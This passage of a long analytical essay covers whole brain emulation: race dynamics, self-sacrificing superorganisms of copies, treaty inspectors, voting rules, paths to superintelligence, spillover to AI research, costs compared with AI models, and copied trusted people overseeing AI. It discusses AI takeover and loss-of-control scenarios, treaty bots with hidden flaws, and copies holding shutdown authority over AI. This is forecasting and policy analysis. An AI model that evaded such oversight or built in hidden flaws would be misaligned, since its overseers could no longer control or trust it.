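Hanson rejected the premise that there had to be a race. If a country that comes second can still buy emulations and prosper, winning alone is worth less. If each 4 in the table were a 2, neither state would gain by rushing while the other is careful, but a state that expected its rival to rush would still rush. Hanson similarly argued in "Total Tech Wars" that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. He worried that loose talk about winner-take-all technologies could help cause one.

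Yudkowsky thought this depended on the technology. Where progress is smooth, nobody can dominate even if rivals refuse to share knowledge. Where it is steeper, a leader who stops sharing can pull away, and expectations matter a lot. There may also be cliffs, where one discovery gives its owner the option to take over, however much everyone shared beforehand. Yudkowsky put AI built from scratch in this last group. Emulation would probably be smoother if computing were the limiting technology, since rivals could all watch prices fall, but discovering a missing rule for how synapses change could be a cliff.

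Miller's scenario is a reason to doubt that a gradual transition would keep power spread out. Years of warning would give governments time to race as well as negotiate. Recent papers about AI built from scratch describe the same problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, and could end with humans losing control of AI altogether. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) doubts that liberal democracy would survive even if America won, because a race leaves too little time and openness for political oversight.

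### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms even if nobody set out to create one. A superorganism here is a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

One advantage of a superorganism is that it can always use its members at their best. People work unevenly because they get tired, bored and distracted. A group could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that file for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after each job, though most people would refuse.

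A group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Its members could agree to limit how many copies of themselves they make, which would keep the group's earnings high without patents or courts. In a market where most emulations earn only enough to pay for their hardware, even a modest advantage would let such a group outbid everyone else for chips.

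Some people might accept these terms because they wouldn't see deletion as death. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. On that view, deleting a copy made this morning is like forgetting a day. Others might see deletion as death and still be willing to die, as soldiers sometimes are.

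Resetting copies would also keep the group's aims fixed. The group would replace each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience could change what it wants. But resetting a copy would erase whatever it had learned. To keep useful knowledge, the group would have to save a new version after training and check that its loyalties had not changed. In the 2008 debate, Shulman suggested that earlier versions could do the checking.

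Restarting would take time as well. If loading the saved file took 13 minutes, a copy restarted after every hour of work would lose almost a fifth of its time. Faster storage would reduce this loss.

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies doing different jobs would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to combine what they learned in one mind. A group that kept copying a single version would have workers who were adequate at every task but worse than specialists. He also thought ordinary contracts could provide most of the benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before it was copied that the copy would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Such emulations would need courts and property rights anyway, to protect them from theft by copies of other templates.

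Shared values have kept families and teams together much better than nations, so Hanson expected emulations to form somewhat larger organisations than humans do, but not worldwide ones. This is a fair objection to the claim that evolution leads naturally to one superorganism, but it is less reassuring about a government that builds one deliberately and is willing to lose some output.

### War, treaties and inspectors who forget

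Superorganisms might be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its population in retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would have to replace deleted members, which it does every day. The comparison assumes that the survivors can rebuild their computers before a third power takes advantage of their weakness.

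A government could staff its police, army and civil service with copies of one saved state. Shulman thought such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship. The threat of prison or death would do little to deter copies willing to die, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that laws might have to punish the group or its creators instead.

The same techniques could make treaties easier to enforce. Two states that distrust each other might agree to limit a dangerous technology but refuse to let foreign inspectors into their laboratories. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Any member could raise the alarm if it saw a violation. The team's outside messages would be short and public, to prevent hidden codes. Afterwards, the inspectors would return to an earlier saved state, so they would forget any military secrets they had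 seen.

The inspectors could be compromised. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", artificial minds that enforce an agreement, and note that one party might build in a hidden flaw that the other misses. If the less skilled party were able to build such a bot, it could do the design and let the more skilled party inspect the result. Bostrom and Shulman also think AI would be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them.

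Shulman suggested that a network of such treaties could grow into what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A singleton would not necessarily mean that one state had won. Yudkowsky wanted some central authority to prevent slavery and endless competition for resources, and suggested that uploads might run it by majority vote. Power would still be spread out if no member could take over the system.

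### Who owns the scans and the chips

Scanning a human brain would probably be expensive at first, so most of the early copies might come from a few people. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for choosing the first person carefully, because the emulation would inherit that person's values. But the people scanned would not necessarily have any power over their copies, since whoever held the scan files would decide how many copies to run and which saved versions to use.

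Leaks would do less to spread power if a few owners had most of the chips. Even if every country obtained the same scan and software, a state with 40% of the world's suitable chips could run 20 times as many emulations as one with 2%. In Shulman's equation, a leak gives everyone the same s and e but leaves h unchanged. Hanson's argument for close competition therefore depends on an open market in computing as well as leaky secrets. A small country could take part by renting computing from data centres, but its copy of the scan and software would be almost useless if the companies that own them, or their governments, refused.

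Computer security would also affect whether power stayed spread out. Bombing a country destroys much of what it produces, but an attacker who hacked into its computers and replaced the emulations could keep the hardware and its output. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time, and more likely to upset the balance between states if computing time was easy to steal. Secure computers would also make it safer to publish emulation software openly, while with insecure ones, publishing might be more dangerous than secrecy.

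A leader might also use the law to make a temporary advantage permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which is about AI more generally, suggests that a country or company could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence while it lasted to shape regulation in its favour.

### One copy, one vote

Copying could also concentrate political power in a democracy. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks what should happen to the principle of one person, one vote when one person can become many. In a country with ten million voters, anyone who could afford to run eleven million copies of a loyal supporter would win every election. Those copies could then rewrite the laws on property and welfare. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a democracy would have to change its voting rules or regulate the creation of such minds.

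Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Somebody with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. Nobody could gain influence by copying. But in the world of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where emulations are copied from about 1,000 people, all the emulations together would have about 1,000 votes, fewer than a small town, even though they did nearly all the work.

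Denying copies any vote would leave humans formally in charge, but it would also resemble older systems in which a minority ruled the people who worked for it. Shulman and Bostrom warn against repeating the arguments once used to justify those systems. They maintain that two minds with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they were created. That principle still allows limits on copying. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably accept such limits too, to prevent the richest candidate from winning by creating the most voters.

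## How would a society of emulations become superintelligent, and how fast?

The first emulations would be no smarter than the people they were copied from. A society of them could become superintelligent by running its members faster, running more of them, selecting and training the best, altering their brains, or having them design AI from scratch. Speed and numbers depend mainly on hardware, which improves in small steps that outsiders can follow, while altering brains and designing AI depend on discoveries, which are much harder to predict.

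### Running faster

An emulated chemist running at five times human speed, roughly the limit on today's hardware, would do five years of thinking in a year. That would be valuable, but five human chemists can do about as much.

Extra speed also doesn't shorten the parts of a job that happen outside the emulation's mind. Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight of them spent thinking and writing and two spent waiting for cells to grow and machines to arrive. At five times real time it would take 3.6 years, and at a thousand times real time still slightly more than two. Mathematics would gain more, because it involves little waiting. Programming would fall in between, because programmers have to wait for tests to run. A test that takes a computer one hour would feel like five hours to an emulation running at five times real time, and like about six weeks to one running at a thousand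 times.

Emulations would probably speed up gradually, as chips and the links between them improve. But an emulation that arrives after decades of hardware progress might run very fast from its first day.

### More emulations, better organised

All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 2,000 emulations, enough to staff one large research institute. After 30 years of falling prices, the same spending on chips might run 65 million, nearly the population of France, and all of them could be scientists. If they worked together well, they would probably count as a collective superintelligence, even though none of them was cleverer than a gifted human.

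Getting emulations to work together well is the difficult part. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected some groups to build the infrastructure that fast emulations would need to function as organisations, and eventually as cities. Coordination is harder if each copy can work only briefly before errors in the model of plasticity build up and its owner has to reset it, because every copy then has to hand its work to the next.

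Such an organisation could solve hard research problems only if each copy lasted long enough to make useful progress. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on two online forums, its author was quite sceptical that 30 minutes would be enough, found five to ten hours just about plausible, and thought a month would probably do. These are guesses, but the author also suggested a way to improve on them. Researchers could ask scientists who had solved a problem in six months whether colleagues would have finished it in another four and a half months, given the best notes the scientists could have written after three. If most of them said yes, handing over the work would have made the second half only 50% longer.

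The author also expected copies of a hundred well-chosen people to achieve far more than copies of one person using the same amount of computing, because each hard problem could go to the right expert. This approach would require scanning many people, so the high price of scans would hold it back in the early years.

If computing is the limiting technology, the population of emulations can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. If emulation arrives late, after computing is already cheap, there could be millions of emulations within months, but they would still have to learn how to divide up research on a scale nobody has tried.

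### Selecting and training the best copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon pointed out that developers could experiment with education as well as biology. Once they found a version that worked, they could copy it onto every available machine.

The gains from selection shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose a company trains many copies of one engineer in different ways, and the results follow a bell curve. The best of 100 copies will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the typical copy. The best of 10,000 will be about 3.9 better, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 100 copies to a million thus gives less than twice the advantage. The copies would also vary less than humanity as a whole, because they all begin with the same brain and upbringing.

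Training also takes time, and an emulation running at five times real time would need two calendar years for a ten-year education. A second round could start from the winner of the first, but the emulation being trained would still be a human brain, so selection and training would raise average ability towards the best that humans can do, and then the gains would slow.

### Could emulations be cheaper without being cleverer?

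Yudkowsky first reacted to Hanson's scenario by calling emulations "nonrecursive", meaning that they would not improve the machinery of their own thinking and then use the improved machinery to improve it again. He saw them as "just people in silicon instead of carbon", and thought a world full of them would be the present world sped up.

Yudkowsky then noticed that Hanson also expected developers to cut the cost of an emulation by several orders of magnitude. He argued that somebody might copy a whole bird without knowing how birds fly, but that making the copy thousands of times more efficient without that knowledge is a much stronger claim. In his view, anyone who could do that to a mind and keep it sane could also upgrade it. Elsewhere in the exchange, he named the difficulty of modifying a brain as one of the drawbacks of emulations. The two remarks are consistent if making an emulation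 cheaper is about as hard as upgrading it, so that developers can do both or neither.

Hanson replies that the first emulation would carry surplus detail, but this explains only the early efficiency gains. After that, in the account that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, developers would have a vast range of ways to expand and reorganise minds. They would find the easy improvements first, leaving the hard ones. Hanson, who had worked in AI, expected these to be "very hard to crack", though a society that rich might manage it.

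The memory an emulation needs helps to settle part of this dispute. Hanson is probably right about computation, because skipping silent synapses and using simpler neurons could cut it by a large factor without anyone learning how a brain forms a plan. But memory is already the main cost, and these savings leave most of it untouched. An emulation that can learn needs about 3.5 petabytes. A thousandth of that is 3.5 terabytes, or about a sixth of a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. To fit a person into so little space, developers would have to either know which synapses matter and what groups of them do, which is the kind of knowledge Yudkowsky had in mind, or train a smaller network to imitate the whole emulation. Training the smaller network might not require that understanding, but developers could keep training it until it outperformed the person, and it would become less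 like that person as they did.

### What drugs and genes suggest about upgrades

The effects of antidepressants, benzodiazepines and the COMT gene variant show that small molecular changes can alter a mind without wrecking it. This suggests that what Shulman called "digital nootropics", software versions of drugs that improve thinking, might work. Developers could also apply such a change to a single type of cell, and undo it by restoring a saved copy of the emulation.

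But none of these examples makes anybody much cleverer, and benzodiazepines impair memory. If a minor chemical adjustment could greatly increase intelligence without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Changes that the body's limits kept from evolving are more promising. A living brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas an emulation could have extra cortex if somebody knew how to connect it.

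*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that making someone substantially smarter would be a much larger intervention than giving them a drug, and drugs already change personality. The effects of altering an emulation might be harder to work out than those of altering an AI whose structure the developers had chosen. As an emulation changes, experience with humans also becomes less reliable for predicting what it will do.

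Developers could still proceed by trial and error. They might make 1,000 altered copies, run each for a subjective year to see whether it is cleverer and still sane, and then alter the best one again. At five times real time, each round would take about ten weeks. At $40,000 an hour per emulation, it would cost $70 billion. At $1.20 an hour, after 30 years of falling prices, a round would cost about $2 million, but twenty rounds would still take four years. Shorter tests would save time but miss faults that take months to appear.

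Most random changes to a working brain would do harm, so this method would also produce many damaged people. Yudkowsky called even Hanson's cost-cutting experiments "completely unethical". Hanson did not find it obviously wrong to experiment on a willing volunteer, or on oneself. Even if he is right, it may be risky to develop a superintelligence from people who would volunteer to have thousands of damaged copies made of themselves.

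Progress in altering emulated brains could therefore be slow for years and then suddenly speed up. If one alteration made emulations much better at learning, their owners could apply it to every copy within days, and the improved copies could look for the next alteration.

### A century of study in eight hours

Emulations might also build a superhuman AI instead of improving their own brains. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine a researcher who could fit a hundred years of studying the relevant work into eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times real time. He asked whether those copies would really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. The copies would also have working brains to experiment on, and could use what they learned about human thought in the AI's design.

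Salamon made a similar point about safety. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. If a project with a similar lead in emulation could run its researchers at a thousand times real time, they would have four thousand years to design careful safety measures.

| Speed (real time = 1) | Time to study for a century | Subjective length of a four-year lead |
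|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3.7 days | 40,000 years |
| 110,000 | 8 hours | 440,000 years |

Shulman's eight hours would take a machine about 22,000 times faster than the estimated limit for 2026 hardware. In eight hours on that hardware, a researcher would get through one working week of reading. Twenty subjective years would still be useful to the emulated safety researchers proposed in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*

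Salamon suggested another benefit of speed: if emulations ran faster whenever computers did, computers would seem to them to stop improving, and dangerous AI experiments would be easier for them to monitor. This works only while better hardware makes emulations faster. If network delays held them at five times real time, a doubling in computing power that took two years would feel to them like it took ten, so they would have some extra time but would still see computers improve.

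Having more emulations could make up for much of the missing speed. Shulman's million copies would do about 83 million researcher-years of work in their month. Emulations running at five times real time on all the world's AI chips in 2026 would do about 830 researcher-years in a month, a hundred-thousandth as much. But the same spending might buy 65 million emulations after 30 years, and even in real time they would do over five million researcher-years a month. This comparison overstates what the larger group could achieve, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and can't be made simultaneously, however many researchers there are.

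### Two transitions instead of one

If emulations are likely to build AI, then emulation does not spare the world the dangers of AI, and it adds some of its own. Bostrom discusses this in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter that *Superintelligence 27*, another instalment of the reading guide, summarises. The world would first go through a transition to emulations and later a second one to AI built from scratch. If the first carries a risk of catastrophe r₁ and the second a risk r₂, then:

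total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk and the transition to emulations carries a 5% risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it lowers the later risk from AI to below about 16%. If the emulation transition carries a 15% risk, the risk from AI has to fall below 6%. These figures are invented to illustrate how much an emulation phase must reduce the risk from AI to offset the risk it adds.

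Bostrom gives several reasons why developing emulations first might make the later transition to AI safer. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the arrival of AI would be less of a jump. A controller is probably more likely to keep control of an AI if their abilities are close. Emulations smarter than today's humans would bring some of the same benefits as making biological humans smarter. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead and so could develop AI without much interference. If hardware limits emulations to a few times human speed, the first benefit would have to come mostly from their numbers. The last benefit requires concentrated power, so it doesn't help the case for emulation as a way to spread power out.

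Bostrom also thought the first transition might be slower than a transition straight to AI, if emulations were less efficient than AI and differed from humans only in speed and number. A slower transition would be easier to control but more likely to end with several powers competing, which Bostrom counted as a disadvantage. The guide questions whether emulation would be slower at all, because there is an unusual reason to expect it to arrive abruptly.

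According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought that emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear. The case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who doubt that unaided humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and weaker for people who worry about a world of competing powers or about AI that borrows from the brain.

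### AI that borrows from the brain

Neuromorphic AI copies some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude, distorted mind. Salamon noted that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up both technologies, but was unsure which would gain more.

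*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it would begin with human values and might find a way to stop dangerous AI. But it argues that researchers will have many partial successes first, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over days, and that AI companies could use these long before anyone had emulated a complete person. The essay concludes that solving nearly all of the problem would be excellent but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would be bad, and that a research programme is much more likely to stop somewhere in that range.

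Where emulation researchers cannot measure something, they will be tempted to fill the gap by training the model until it works, which makes it more capable but no more human. And if a team emulates a mouse before attempting a human, others could take its model of mouse cortex, make it much larger and train it. The years of work on animals would give governments warning of human emulation, but they would also give AI developers time to borrow from the research. At least one company, Flourish, is already looking for such ideas. It has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists hopes that detailed brain data will help reveal the brain's "core algorithm".

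### Replies to the spillover argument

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, agreed with the essay about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but defended mapping the brain's wiring, or connectome. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, and that a connectome would add little about this method to the tens of thousands of existing papers on the mouse cortex. A connectome is a snapshot, so it may show what an animal knows but will reveal little about how it learns. It could clarify a different part of the brain, made up of a few thousand small groups of neurons that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at this rate the job would take centuries. Knowing how these groups work might help people build AI that cares about others.

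Byrnes also doubted that anyone could get far by emulating a brain without understanding it. He said that even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. Another participant observed that developers can read every internal number in a large language model but still have no theory of how it works. A perfect recording of a brain might likewise fail to explain how the brain works.

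Another objection was that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from neuroscience, so the spillover hardly matters. The author replied that it would matter during a ban on advanced AI. Governments can restrict giant data centres more easily than ideas, and emulation research might keep producing the ideas the ban was meant to hold back. This is a good reply, but the harm it describes depends on a ban that does not exist.

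Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it may be safer for scanning to come before a full understanding of the brain, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They described this prediction as weaker than their main one, that sooner is safer. Scanning first should also reduce the spillover to AI development, since developers gain less from images they cannot interpret. However, emulation would arrive with less warning if brain modelling came last.

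Their tentative support for open research is harder to reconcile with the spillover argument. Publishing the software would help prevent one group from dominating emulation, but it would also give AI companies every partial result.

### Would $100 million make any difference?

The 2026 memo tries to measure the spillover. It estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of current progress in AI, so a year of relevant neuroscience brings advanced AI forward by about 11 days. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on that kind of neuroscience:

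speed-up = 365 days × 3% × 7% = about 0.8 days

The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 days and 4 days. The 3% is a judgement based on the history of AI. Even on a generous count, neuroscience contributed about 20% of the major innovations in deep learning overall, about 5% of those in the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. The high estimate roughly allows for a 20% chance each decade that AI is missing something fundamental that neuroscience could supply, saving five years.

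This is a useful answer to the claim that any money spent on emulation is dangerous, but a weaker one to the essay, which is about what happens if the research succeeds. The memo treats $100 million of emulation research as average neuroscience research, which has contributed little to AI partly because nobody has yet worked out how the brain learns. A complete programme would also cost far more. If the effect scales with spending, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 80 days, or 400 on the high estimate. A programme that discovered the rules of plasticity might speed up AI much more than an estimate based on its budget, or not at all if AI companies already had better methods.

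### How long an emulation phase would last

Salamon called emulation "not a stable state". If human researchers can design advanced AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so the emulation phase ends when they succeed or when somebody permanently stops the research. Hanson's hard problems could delay this, but a society whose best minds worked on them at low cost would probably solve them before long.

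The time emulations would need to build a superhuman AI depends on how many there are and how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose the work would take another million researcher-years, including a chain of successive discoveries that would take 20 years at human speed. Running at five times real time, 2,000 emulations would need a century to do this work, so they would make little difference and the pace would depend mostly on human researchers. At the same speed, 65 million emulations could do a million researcher-years of work in about a day, but the chain of discoveries would still take four years. Experiments that cannot be sped up would add to that time.

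On these assumptions, an emulation phase would be a short prelude to superintelligence, lasting years or perhaps a few decades. Institutions would have enough time to respond if emulations started out scarce and expensive, but barely enough if they arrived by the million. Prolonging the phase would require every owner of emulations to give up improving them or replacing them with AI. A single dominant power could impose that rule, but competing owners would each have a reason to break it, so the phase would probably end sooner the more widely power was spread.

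## Now that AI is ahead, could emulation still matter?

*The Age of Em* works out what would happen if emulations were the first cheap human-level AI, as Hanson explained in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. By late 2026, AI built from scratch was much closer than emulations to being that first AI. Emulation could still matter if AI helped people build it and copied humans could do something that AI could not.

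### Where the two technologies stand

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

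In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Emulation's great advantage was supposed to be large teams of copied minds, which AI developers already have.

Brain models still cannot learn, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) noted of Eon's virtual fly in December. Schons gives these forecasts for the first convincing emulations:

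| Brain | Date | Cost | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Within 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 years |

The mouse and human dates assume success with a smaller brain first, and the costs could easily be ten times higher. By comparison, the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

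### Hanson's revised expectations

In the 2008 debate, Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first, while Yudkowsky expected AI to. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions written about 15 years later, gives this point to Yudkowsky but treats it as weak evidence about who was the better forecaster, because both men had said they were very unsure of the dates. It puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, partly because he expected improvements to pass easily from one AI project to another. AI has advanced a long way since the review, so Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would come first looks stronger now than it did then.

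Hanson's dates for AI help explain why he still expected emulations first. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* reports that in 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. In early 2024 he discussed full human-level AI arriving in 60 to 90 years, according to the episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*. That would be between 2084 and 2114, after most of Schons's range for a human emulation. Anyone who thinks AI is that far off can expect emulation first without being optimistic about neuroscience. METR's results make such late dates for AI hard to defend.

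About ten years after the book came out, Hanson said in an Info-Tech Research Group interview, *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, that he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the book's scenario would be "put off for longer than I had hoped". He still saw "a substantial chance" that emulations would be the first human-level AI. He also defended the book more modestly, arguing that a scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one in a hundred books about the future. That is a fair reason to study emulation, though it gives little reason to expect it. He was still presenting the scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk at a Foresight Institute event (Hanson, 2026).

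Schons took up emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, hoping that AI that took its thinking from human brains would share human values. He is less sure of that now, given how fast AI is advancing, and puts more weight on emulation as a tool for science and mental health research.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, predicted that simulated brains would "arrive late to the party" and matter little to the economy, since planes are not simulated birds. Another replied that people used carrier pigeons thousands of years before planes. But pigeons breed without anyone knowing how to build one, whereas copying a brain requires scanning and modelling technology, which has developed more slowly than AI.

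### Could AI bring emulation forward?

According to the memo, some steps would still take time even if AGI arrived tomorrow. AGI could very quickly trace neurons, correct the tracing, design experiments and improve simulation software, but it could not make cells mature sooner or chemicals soak into tissue faster. A project would still have to find the rules by which neurons and synapses change, test the whole method on mice, and then scan a human, largely in that order.

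Finding the rules might take millions of small experiments. Technicians would grow a neuron of a known type in a dish, stimulate it, wait for a set time, preserve it chemically and measure its molecules. Preserving the neuron kills it, so each experiment captures a single moment. At $30–100 each, a million experiments would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. More money would not shorten the one to three months the neurons take to mature.

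Simulations could replace some of this work. Researchers have simulated ten seconds of one chemical pathway, molecule by molecule, in a dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. It took about 2,400 hours of processor time. Simulating enough pathways for long enough to study learning would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per run on AI chips. But because a simulation shows every moment instead of one, each run might replace 10 to 100 experiments in a dish. AI could also make the simulations cheaper, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but it can do little to lower the cost of growing cells.

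Even an optimistic cycle of scanning, building and testing in mice takes two months, and the first attempt might not work. The human scan then needs several weeks of chemical preparation, no matter how many microscopes are available. By the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in two months instead of a year would take 96,000 microscopes instead of 16,000, with parts costing $6–12 billion.

According to the memo, a human emulation would come about six months after AGI if everything worked the first time and the project spent around $10 billion on equipment. More than a year is more realistic, and a careful team might also test the method on monkeys. Even a year looks short, because it depends on fast microscopes sharper than any that exist and on catching slow faults in the model quickly. If the emulation ran at five times real time, a fault that appears after a year of thinking would take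 ten weeks to show up, and checking a repair would take another ten.

The memo is still far more optimistic than Schons about what AI could do for emulation. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the memo's timetable held, the first human emulation could run in the early 2030s, about 15 years ahead of Schons's date. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains would multiply, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps that can each fail and relies on skills that people take years to learn in a laboratory. The two forecasts differ largely over whether AI could run laboratories and factories as well as it writes software. Most of the obstacles Schons describes would remain if AI could do only desk work.

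There are other reasons to think emulation might come sooner. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) compared essays from 2014 with what neuroscientists have done since, and concluded that people are "very bad at predicting exponential technology". Mineault also found that naming a useful capability had helped the field obtain it, even when the first proposed method failed. Somebody may likewise find a way to scan brains that no current estimate includes.

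The memo also acknowledges that spending as much on emulation as on AI would bring the dates forward, but says this is unlikely to happen before AGI arrives. It puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions on AI.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, has tried to speed up the field. Its *Neurotech workshops reports* describes a 2023 workshop, chaired by Sandberg, on which approaches to emulation could move faster with a coordinated effort. Its *Advancing Safe AI* (2024) reports on a second meeting, where 60 experts discussed whether emulation could guide efforts to make AI safe. The programme in its *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included "lo-fi" approaches, which would presumably copy the brain in less detail. These might arrive years before a full emulation,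 but they would be least reliable at reproducing the traits that make a particular person worth emulating.

A one-year lag would matter because AI would keep improving. If time horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in that year.

### What an hour of thought would cost

An AI model needs far less hardware than an emulation. The memo assumes that a leading model occupies 8 to 16 chips, and that future ones may need 100 or more. At $2 per chip per hour, the costs compare as follows:

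| Worker | Cost of an hour's thought |
|---|---|
| Emulation in real time | $40,000 |
| Emulation at five times real time | $8,000 |
| Senior knowledge worker | $200 |
| AI model using 100 chips | $200 |
| AI model using 8 to 16 chips | $16–32 |

The table makes emulations look more competitive than they are, because an AI model writes much faster than a person. A leading model can write a 2,000-word memo in about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which cost between 3 and 9 cents. An emulation that took three hours in real time to write the same memo would cost $120,000. Even if the model wrote a hundred times as much text while planning and redrafting, it would be more than ten thousand times cheaper.

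Copying makes the gap more obvious. Ten thousand emulations working for 88 hours, as the agents did on the fluid-flow problem, would cost $35 billion. They would also need 200 million chips, five times the memo's forecast for the world's total at the end of 2026.

Cheaper chips would eventually let emulations undercut human workers, but they would also make AI cheaper, so the cost gap between emulations and AI would remain. And if people need AGI to build emulations, emulations will enter a market where AI already does most intellectual work for no more than a human would charge. Hanson's wage argument assumes that employers have nothing cheaper than an emulation to copy.

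### Compressing an emulation

Distillation is the most likely way to narrow the gap. To match the knowledge worker, the smaller network would have to cost 200 times less to run than the full emulation does in real time. If it needed only Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, about 15 chips could run it for $30 an hour. But nobody knows whether training would produce a network that efficient that is still recognisably the same person.

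How long developers would have to run the emulation to train the smaller network depends on what data they can use. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train one network per region on the spikes that enter and leave it, and every second of emulated life would give them an enormous amount of data. If they could use only what the emulation said and did, they would get far less data per second and would have to run it for much longer.

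Capturing how a person's beliefs change over years would be especially expensive. Simulating ten subjective years of one emulation's life would cost $3.5 billion if it ran in real time, or $700 million if it ran five times faster and finished in two calendar years. Running many copies for a few weeks each would be quicker, but none of them would show how the person changes over ten years. The method is also morally troubling if emulations are conscious, since it would use years of somebody's life as training data.

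A compressed copy might talk exactly like its template in ordinary conversation but behave differently during a coup. Training rewards the network for being right about situations that occur in the data, so its errors would tend to be concentrated in rare situations. Those errors might not matter to a company that wanted a cheap accountant, but they would remove much of the copy's value to a government that had copied someone for their judgement in emergencies.

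Compression is also unlikely to make emulations competitive with AI at ordinary work. Evolution had to build the brain from slow cells, and much of it controls the body or does other things unrelated to abstract thought. A faithful copy has to reproduce a person's mistakes and limits, while AI developers can train those away.

### Copies of trusted people

Now that AI is ahead, emulation would have to offer something that AI could not, and the most common suggestion is trust. AI developers cannot yet be sure that a very capable AI shares their aims, but most people know someone they would trust with a difficult decision. If that person could be copied, the copies could check the AI's work, do safety research or hold the authority to shut systems down.

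Emulations would be few and expensive. One per cent of the world's AI chips could support about 20 of them, at a cost of $7 billion a year. Even if the emulations ran at five times real time, the same money would buy 40 times as many hours of work from living experts. The scan needed to make an emulation would also kill the person being scanned.

The copies might also be less trustworthy than the people they were made from. Small errors in simulating the synapses might impair an emulation in ways that a short interview would miss. And nobody has observed how even a reliable person behaves after learning that they are one of 20 copies running in a data centre, with power over the world's most important technology.

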